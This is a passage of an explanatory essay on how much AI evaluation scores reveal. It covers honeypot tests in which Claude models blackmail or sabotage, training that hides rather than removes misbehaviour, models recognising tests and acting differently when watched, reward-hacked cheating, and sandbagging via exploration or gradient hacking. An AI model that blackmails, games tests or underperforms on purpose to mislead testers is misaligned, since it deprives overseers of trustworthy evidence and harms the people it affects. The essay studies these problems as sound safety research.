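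The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. Each scenario gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A language model then removed every transcript in which the AI took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) only reduced misbehaviour to 15 per cent.

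They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted these instructions before training. The AI had also refused to misbehave in the first set of transcripts, but now it discussed its ethical obligations as well. In one transcript, it considers changing some performance data, reasons that this would be falsification, and decides to report the unfair comparison openly. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and training on a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 per cent.

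| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, refused with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The small effect of the first dataset is surprising because its scenarios were so close to the test. It doesn't contradict the finding that a model can fit any short list of answers, since the honeypots weren't in the training data. One likely reason is that fine-tuning hardly changes answers a model already gives, and Sonnet 4 already refused the bait most of the time. The average transcript was also about 3,000 tokens long, and little of it concerned the decision to refuse. Responses with ethical reasoning differed more from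 what the model would have written anyway, so training on them had more to change.

### Advice to people with a dilemma

The most efficient dataset was the one least like the test. It consists of conversations in which the model advises a user who has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The model has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues used 3 million tokens of these conversations to match the result of 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios.

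Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to agree more closely with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved on 19 per cent of the honeypot tests, hardly less than the original model, so the choice of topic wasn't enough by itself.

The researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did better on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of honeypot-like scenarios. Most of the improvement those models showed on the honeypots did not carry over to the audit.

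Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same family of tests, so the scores alone would have made the two models look equally safe. But in situations far from its training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, none of which Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Training had largely removed the behavior that the test could detect, but much of the underlying problem remained.

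The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives another explanation for Sonnet 4.5's apparently perfect behaviour in Anthropic's misalignment tests: the model had recognised that it was being tested. The two explanations are compatible, because training on thousands of artificial dilemmas might also make it easier for a model to recognise the next one.

### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail mostly on a gap in earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They argue that when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. One result supports this explanation. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had partly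 tied good behaviour to the name.

The researchers therefore tried to change the model's default behaviour. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of generated fiction about AIs that act in line with the constitution. The stories weren't aimed at blackmail or the other honeypots. After the same general fine-tuning, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't trained on the stories. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rate is higher than Sonnet 4's 22 per cent because it comes from a different model and covers only the blackmail test.

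Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. Many of the stories portray an AI with good mental health, for example one that sets boundaries and stays calm in a difficult conversation, but any stories about kind AIs might work just as well. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even Opus 4.5, however, still gave different answers to questions about what Claude believes and questions about what "you" believe.

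Superficial changes to the training format also helped. The researchers took chats in which users make harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Honeypot scores then improved slightly faster during reinforcement learning. Some of the model's earlier failures may therefore have come from the unfamiliar format of agent prompts.

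The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on a related experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained a model on documents explaining its intended values before training it on examples of the behaviour. For Qwen3-32B, this reduced misbehaviour in shutdown scenarios from 54 to 7 per cent. The team didn't test whether the effect would persist after reinforcement learning.

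Li and colleagues also trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical statements of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these tastes to pro-American values, and the second's attributed them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible art and fashion. Both copies had learned the same target outputs, so those outputs alone can't have determined how the models behaved elsewhere.

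### Rewarding good behaviour in general

OpenAI has tried to improve model behaviour broadly through reinforcement learning. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that test these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. It also wrote criteria for a good response. The researchers trained one model on 95 per cent standard data and 5 per cent such conversations, and a comparison model on standard data alone, using the same amount of computation for each.

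The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The evaluations came from many developers and differed in format, subject and scoring. This variety matters because a model's doing well on one such evaluation is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Among OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on two alignment evaluations was about 0.11.

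Some of the 53 evaluations covered the same fields as the training conversations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose special conversations were all about health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A third model, trained without conversations on health or science, improved on health evaluations, so the gains didn't depend on practising the subject of the test.

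The researchers checked several other explanations:

- *The conversations themselves.* They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven of them.
- *Refusals.* A model that refuses more requests can look safer. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats. But when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
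- *Recognising the test.* Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which should look less like tests. The model did better on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points.

The average gain on the other 37 evaluations is about 11.5 points, roughly three times the gain on real data. This may be because the model behaved better when it recognised a test, but the two groups of evaluations also measure different things and may leave different amounts of room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out test recognition as a partial cause.

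A model that recognises a test may still behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the evaluation itself. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they would ignore one. It was still useful for ranking the models, because those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

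Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, which can cause the kind of emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Its score on a general misalignment evaluation fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for an earlier model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. The smaller drop might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits.

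### Good examples with bad effects nearby

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that training a model on harmless examples can do harm. In one experiment, they fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is the right thing to do, such as making research data available to other scientists. They then asked the models how to handle sensitive data, such as the personal records of an app's users.

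The fine-tuning raised the share of the models' answers to these privacy questions that were seriously inappropriate from between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent. Training on animal breeding, where selection by sex is normal, had a larger effect on questions about equality between men and women. The rate of inappropriate answers rose from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent.

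Three general alignment tests showed little change. On the questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, for example, no model gave bad answers more than 2 per cent of the time. The damage was mostly in the area paired with the training data, so a developer who checked each training example and then ran a general safety test would probably have missed it.

Bakman and colleagues wrote the privacy questions to resemble the training questions, which made the confusion more likely. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The models' internal representations of the two kinds of question were already very similar before fine-tuning, and training shifted them in similar directions. The overlap h(x)·h(x′) in the formula for the last layer predicts this sort of transfer, whether or not the trained behaviour is appropriate in the new context.

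Adding general safety examples didn't reliably help with the privacy questions, even when they outnumbered the other training examples four to one, but adding good answers to privacy questions did. Training examples close to the test repaired a real fault here because the fault was narrow. Kutasov and colleagues similarly think it sensible to train directly against a specific trick for getting round a model's safeguards, but not against a blackmail test that represents a much wider failure.

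The wording of a value barely helps developers predict how training a model on it will affect the model's behaviour on other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained separate models to follow 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how training on each value changed behaviour on the others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect that training on one had on the other. Similarity based on the model's internal activations had a higher correlation, 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

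A model can also learn about how a task is scored. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary version did. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. A safety test with no sign of a grader would not have revealed this.

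Researchers at Anthropic still regard narrow generalisation as an unsolved problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had reported that training on advice, documents and stories carried over to very different tests. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues arrived at those datasets after trying others that transferred much less.

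### Choosing the model that scores best

A test can influence a model even if nothing resembling it enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same held-out test as one way that information about a test can leak. A developer might train ten variants of a model, run them all on the test and release the highest scorer. The released parameters then depend on the test, even though no variant was trained on it.

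Suppose each of the ten variants would get 70 per cent of an unlimited supply of questions right. On a test of 500 questions, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of ten scores will average about 73.2 per cent, and the best of a hundred about 75.1. The winner would still average 70 per cent on fresh tests. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

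If the variants differ in ability, selecting the highest scorer also finds better models. When ability and chance contribute equally to the variation in scores, the highest-scoring of ten variants is about 4.5 points above the average. On average, half of that lead comes from ability and half from luck, so the published score is too high even when the developer has made a good choice.

Picking one of ten variants this way conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the test, whereas the answer key to 500 four-option questions contains 1,000 bits. Many rounds of feedback, however, can reveal the whole key. Someone who submits a list of answers, then changes one at a time and watches the score, can identify each correct option with at most two further submissions, or about 1,000 for the whole test. Few developers would do this deliberately, but repeatedly adjusting the training data in response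 to a score also leaks information about the answers, though less efficiently.

Optimising for test scores can still produce improvements that carry over beyond the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would raise a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. Each agent worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or flattery, and could repeatedly try methods and compare their scores.

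The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Working on several benchmarks at once may have helped, since a trick that suits the format of one test is less likely to work on the others. The agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks.

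## What an evaluation score still shows

A high score can come from ability, memorized answers, practice with the format, or choosing the best of many variants. To work out how much a score should change our minds, we can compare how likely it would be if the model had the property we are testing for and if it didn't.

Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has some property, such as refusing to blackmail people, and that it doesn't. Models with the property pass a test 95 per cent of the time, and models without it pass 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives

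odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with the property ÷ chance of a pass without it)

The prior odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so a pass raises the probability that the model has the property from 50 per cent to 4.75/5.75, or about 83 per cent. A failure would lower it to about 6 per cent. If training has made models without the property pass 95 per cent of the time as well, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent whether the model passes or fails.

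How much a score shows, then, depends on how easily training could have produced it without the property being tested. Training could very easily make a chatbot answer "No" to a question about consciousness, whether or not the chatbot is conscious. But it could hardly have produced a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before without giving the model the ability to solve it.

Outsiders seldom know how a developer trained a model. If there is a 30 per cent chance that training took the second form, a model without the property has a 42.5 per cent chance of passing (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 95). A pass then raises the probability that the model has the property to 69 per cent, so it is still evidence, but weaker than if the second form of training were ruled out. Researchers have tried several ways to strengthen this evidence.

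### New questions

Testers can write new questions after a model has finished training. This works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones and nothing very similar was already in circulation. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Image classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. The researchers attributed the drops more to slightly harder images than to overfitting to the old test sets. GSM1k, released in 2024, is a similar remake of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Some families of language models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well as before.

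Since then, some test makers have begun renewing their tests regularly instead of rebuilding them once. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for example, use recently released questions and programming problems, as Tan, Li and Shen (2026) note in *Uncheatable Eval*. But models may already have seen similar questions. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, mentions that similar versions of several problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition were online before the contest.

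Testing a model on new questions of the same type doesn't remove the effects of practice either. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model on ordinary instructions mixed with some questions from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Each leaked question appeared three times. The model got 98 per cent of the leaked questions right, compared with 29 per cent for a model trained without them. On TruthfulQA questions that had not leaked, it got 86 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent for the other model.

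Leaking MMLU questions instead raised accuracy on the unleaked ones only from 41 to 48 per cent. The right answers in TruthfulQA probably share features that a model can pick up without learning any new facts. A tester who wrote new questions in the style of TruthfulQA would have missed most of the inflation in the score.

Asking each question repeatedly and in several forms makes a test more demanding. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. If each answer has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model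 gets four in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row 61 per cent.

Changing a question so that it has a different answer can expose memorisation, but repeating the same question doesn't, because a model can recite a stored answer as reliably as it can work one out. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five existing models had got it wrong in four tries, so their figures probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. They published about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private.

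### Scoring by compression

A test doesn't need questions at all. Tan, Li and Shen measured how well 80 base models predict newly published fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. A model's total loss on a text, in bits, is the length to which it can compress that text, so they score it by

compression rate = 100 × (bits needed with the model's help) ÷ (8 × bytes in the original text)

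An article of 10,000 bytes takes up 80,000 bits. A model that can encode it in 4,800 bits has a compression rate of 6 per cent. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 averaged that rate on text from July 2026, while a Falcon model with half a billion parameters averaged 9.9 per cent.

This test has no answer key to leak and no answer format to practise. A developer could train on more text of the kinds the test uses, but that would also make the model better at predicting such text. Models with lower compression rates on scientific papers and code tended to have higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of −0.88. MMLU scores of base models therefore still seem to reflect some ability that carries over to new text, although part of the correlation must come from larger models doing better on both tests.

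The method applies only to base models and can't show whether a chatbot follows instructions or resists blackmail. New articles may also repeat old text. Developers can train on the articles once they are public, so Tan, Li and Shen have to keep replacing them.

### Private and random tests

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that keeping test tasks secret can help even when none have leaked. In its setup, an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and a developer then trains whatever model it expects to score best. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If that list omits something people need, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer will train the best model for them.

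Now let the evaluator draw one task at random from a private collection. The developer's best plan is to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Truong and colleagues proved that the resulting model's average performance, weighted by how much each task matters to society, then satisfies

shortfall from the best possible model ≤ 4 × B × D

Here B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task, and D is the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the tasks' real importance. If the developer thinks an English task is 70 per cent likely, but English makes up half of what people need, D is 0.2. With scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall could then be as large as 0.8, so the guarantee is useful only when the developer's beliefs are much closer to the tasks' real importance.

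The evaluator gains most when the developer overestimates how much the private collection covers. The developer may then prepare for a safety problem it knows about, even if the evaluator has never heard of that problem. But a developer that correctly guesses the collection is narrow will train for only a narrow range of problems.

Every round of testing also tells the developer something about the task collection. Using fewer tasks reveals less but makes the score noisier. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the error is about 20 points with one task and about 4 with 25. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep adding tasks in neglected areas, for instance after users report failures. In their simulations, the harm from leaked information kept growing without these additions, but peaked and then declined with them. The worst policy was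 to publish every task and rarely update the list, which they say many benchmarks do.

The simulations used invented developers, and real companies may respond differently. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, its broken tasks could have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Detecting contamination

If only a public test is available, researchers can try to find out whether a model has seen it. One method is to give the model the start of each question and check whether it can write the rest, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Anand tried this on seven open models, with problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 as a control.

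Given the first 80 per cent of a problem, the models completed 6.2 per cent of the AIME 2026 problems word for word, although the competition took place after all seven models were released. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. Given 60 per cent or less, the models produced no exact matches on either competition. The earlier finding about Qwen2.5-Math-7B still holds, because that test used the first 60 per cent of each problem and counted only exact matches.

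Looser scoring gives more false alarms. When Anand also counted close matches, the method flagged 31.5 per cent of the MATH-500 problems where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had at most eight words left to write, but only 5.5 per cent of those where it had at least 25.

The method may also miss contamination. DeepSeek fine-tuned two small reasoning models from Qwen2.5-Math models, yet the fine-tuned models could complete almost no problems that other model families couldn't. They may have lost the ability to recite the questions but kept the benefit of the stored solutions, though Anand doesn't consider this proven.

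Other detectors look for statistical signs of training, such as an unusually low loss. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of these detectors on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one experiment, they used each detector to check whether Pythia models of four sizes had trained on each of eight sets of text. The models had trained on four of the sets.

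- *LLM Dataset Inference* compares the model's behaviour on the suspect text with its behaviour on similar text that it can't have seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases. But if the two sets differ in style or difficulty, it can mistake the difference for contamination.
- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates its own comparison text, so it needs no unseen set. It was right in 12 cases, because 2,000 examples were too few to learn to write convincing text.
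- *CoDeC* checks whether showing the model another example from the same set makes it less confident. It judged every set contaminated, and so was right in 16 cases.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for such failures. The comparison text may not match the suspect text, or the audit may be too small to detect the contamination. A negative result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and on the auditor's access to the model.

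Detectors are least accurate on questions that appeared only once or twice in training. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector based on internal activations that scored 54 for questions seen once and 52 for those seen twice, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that a few copies of a test in the training data hardly raised scores. *Excess Separability* proposes that test makers set aside a random share of the questions when they release a test, so that auditors have unseen questions that match the published ones.

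*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning after contamination makes the contamination harder to detect.

Suppose half of a test has leaked, and a model gets 90 per cent of the leaked questions and 50 per cent of the others right. It scores 70 per cent. Chai and colleagues found that a fairly good detector missed about 14 per cent of leaked questions when it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean ones. Removing the questions it flags would lower the score to 55 per cent, close to the true 50. If 80 per cent of the test had leaked, the score would fall from 82 to 65 per cent, which is still 15 points too high. Removing questions flagged at random wouldn't change the expected score.

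Chai and colleagues instead try to correct the model's answers by making small changes to the numbers that represent each question's words, so that the model answers more as it did before fine-tuning. On leaked TruthfulQA questions, this lowered a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 99 to 54 per cent, compared with 47 for a model trained without the leak. A Mistral model fell from 98 to 53 per cent, still far above the 29 per cent scored by the version trained without the leak. The correction also lowered scores on an unrelated test by up to about 4 points. It requires access to the model's weights and a less contaminated version of the model, and it may undo real improvements from fine-tuning, because these also make the model differ from its earlier version.

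### Tests far from the training data

Testers can also keep a suspect test and add one that the same training is unlikely to have affected. In the opening example, one pass raises the probability from 50 to 83 per cent. A pass on a second, independent test with the same pass rates raises it to 96 per cent. If the training that let a model pass the first test also lets it pass the second, the second pass does not raise the probability further.

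For this reason, auditors should choose tasks that differ from the training examples in format and setting, not only in wording. Anthropic's audit of other kinds of misconduct did this and found problems that weren't visible from near-perfect blackmail scores. The approach depends on auditors thinking of situations the training didn't cover, and on the developer not training on the audit later. It also works better for finding problems than for ruling them out, because one clear failure shows that a problem exists, while a model that passes every test may still fail in a situation nobody tried.

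### When rankings survive

People often use scores only to choose between models. If contamination adds 10 points to every model's score, models that would otherwise score 60, 70 and 80 per cent get 70, 80 and 90, and their order stays the same. Their order changes only when some models gain more than others.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for such differences among 47 public models. They compared the models' answers to 3,691 questions from four popular tests with their answers to reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Rewording can also make a question harder for every model, so they compared each model's drop in score with that of a clean model or of the other models.

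They checked the method on 74 fine-tuned models whose exposure to the tests was known, including some uncontaminated controls. Fine-tuning on the original test questions gave models an average advantage of 19 percentage points on the original wording. Models trained only on the tests' official practice questions showed no such advantage.

Among the public models, the rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly generated questions replaced the reworded ones. Only three of 188 combinations of model and test showed an advantage by both measures. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, at 16 points with rewording and 6 with new questions. In a simulation, the rankings didn't change much until half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions.

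The study can't measure how much scores are inflated in general, because its method doesn't detect a gain that all the models share. But it shows that the models had gained by similar amounts on these four tests. The models date from Llama 3's time or earlier, before developers used reinforcement learning as heavily as they do now. They also differ widely in ability, which makes a stable order more likely. Newer models can differ more in contamination. ERNIE, for example, fell from first to last of four models when Liu and colleagues marked its leaked answers wrong.

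A stable ranking doesn't help when a decision depends on the score itself. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. If every model's score is inflated by 10 points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that should score 45 per cent scores 55, and the developer adds safeguards unnecessarily. On a test of good behaviour, the same inflation leads to too little caution, because a developer could measure misbehaviour in 1 per cent of cases and release a model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of real ones. Comparing the model with its competitors wouldn't reveal the problem if they had all been trained towards the same test.

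### How far to distrust scores

Some critics go further and reject benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that evaluators can rarely rule out contamination, which makes a score weaker evidence of a capability. They also point out that leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, compared with over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, though they grant that the newer tasks were harder.

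Possible contamination weakens the inference but does not necessarily defeat it. In the opening example, a 30 per cent chance of misleading training lowered the probability after a pass from 83 to 69 per cent, still well above 50. When researchers reworded or slightly altered questions, large models lost some points but kept most of their scores.

The low scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't last either. Even if the best later models passed every task OpenAI considered broken, they must have solved about 72 per cent of the others.

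Landgrebe and Smith also argue that real situations keep changing, so success on data like the training data doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. That is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar problems, and models have done well on some of them. Kelly and colleagues mention the formally verified progress that AI made on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 2026. No solution had been published, so the training data can't have included one. Such a result is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but little evidence of how the same model would behave when someone tries to shut it down.

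### What a failure shows

A model can also score low on a task it is able to do, because it misunderstands the format, refuses to answer or deliberately performs badly. Hubinger argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that failure is much stronger evidence of inability if the model has been fine-tuned on the task.

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be able or unable to do a task. Without fine-tuning, an able model fails the test 30 per cent of the time and an unable one 99 per cent of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the model can do the task from 50 to 23 per cent. Thorough fine-tuning might reduce these failure rates to 2 and 95 per cent. A failure would then lower the probability from 50 to 2 per cent.

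The test questions must differ from those used in fine-tuning, because even a model without the ability could memorise the training answers. Hubinger would divide one set of questions at random, fine-tune on one part and test on the other. Each kind of test depends on a different assumption about how the model might avoid showing its ability.

| Test | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | The model doesn't choose its answers to mislead the tester (*evaluation gaming*) |
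| Reinforcement learning on the task | The model doesn't avoid successful attempts so that training never rewards them (*exploration hacking*) |
| Fine-tuning on example answers from the same source | The model doesn't interfere with how training changes it (*gradient hacking*) |

Reinforcement learning failed to teach the eight-digit codes because training can't reward an answer that the model never samples. Exploration hacking would exploit the same weakness. Testers can get the model started by adding example answers, if people know how to write them. Gradient hacking would require a model to predict how training will change its own weights. Hubinger expects this to be very difficult, so testers can probably trust fine-tuning on examples until models are far beyond human ability.

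Even without any hacking, a failure shows only that this model couldn't learn the task from this training. For example, gradient descent can't learn the parity rule, even though a small network can represent it. A failure after a short or badly tuned training run shows even less. A success doesn't show that the model could already do the task, because fine-tuning may have taught it. This doesn't matter if the tester wants to know what someone else could train the model to do.

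Fine-tuning a model can't show how it behaves by default. If a model passes a blackmail test after training against blackmail, we learn that it can behave well, but not whether it would have done so without the training. Models that recognise tests can also act differently when they don't think they are being tested, so their scores may not reflect how they behave elsewhere. Hubinger therefore thinks testers need to understand an advanced model's internal workings to judge what it will try to do, but leaves open how they could check that they understand them well enough.
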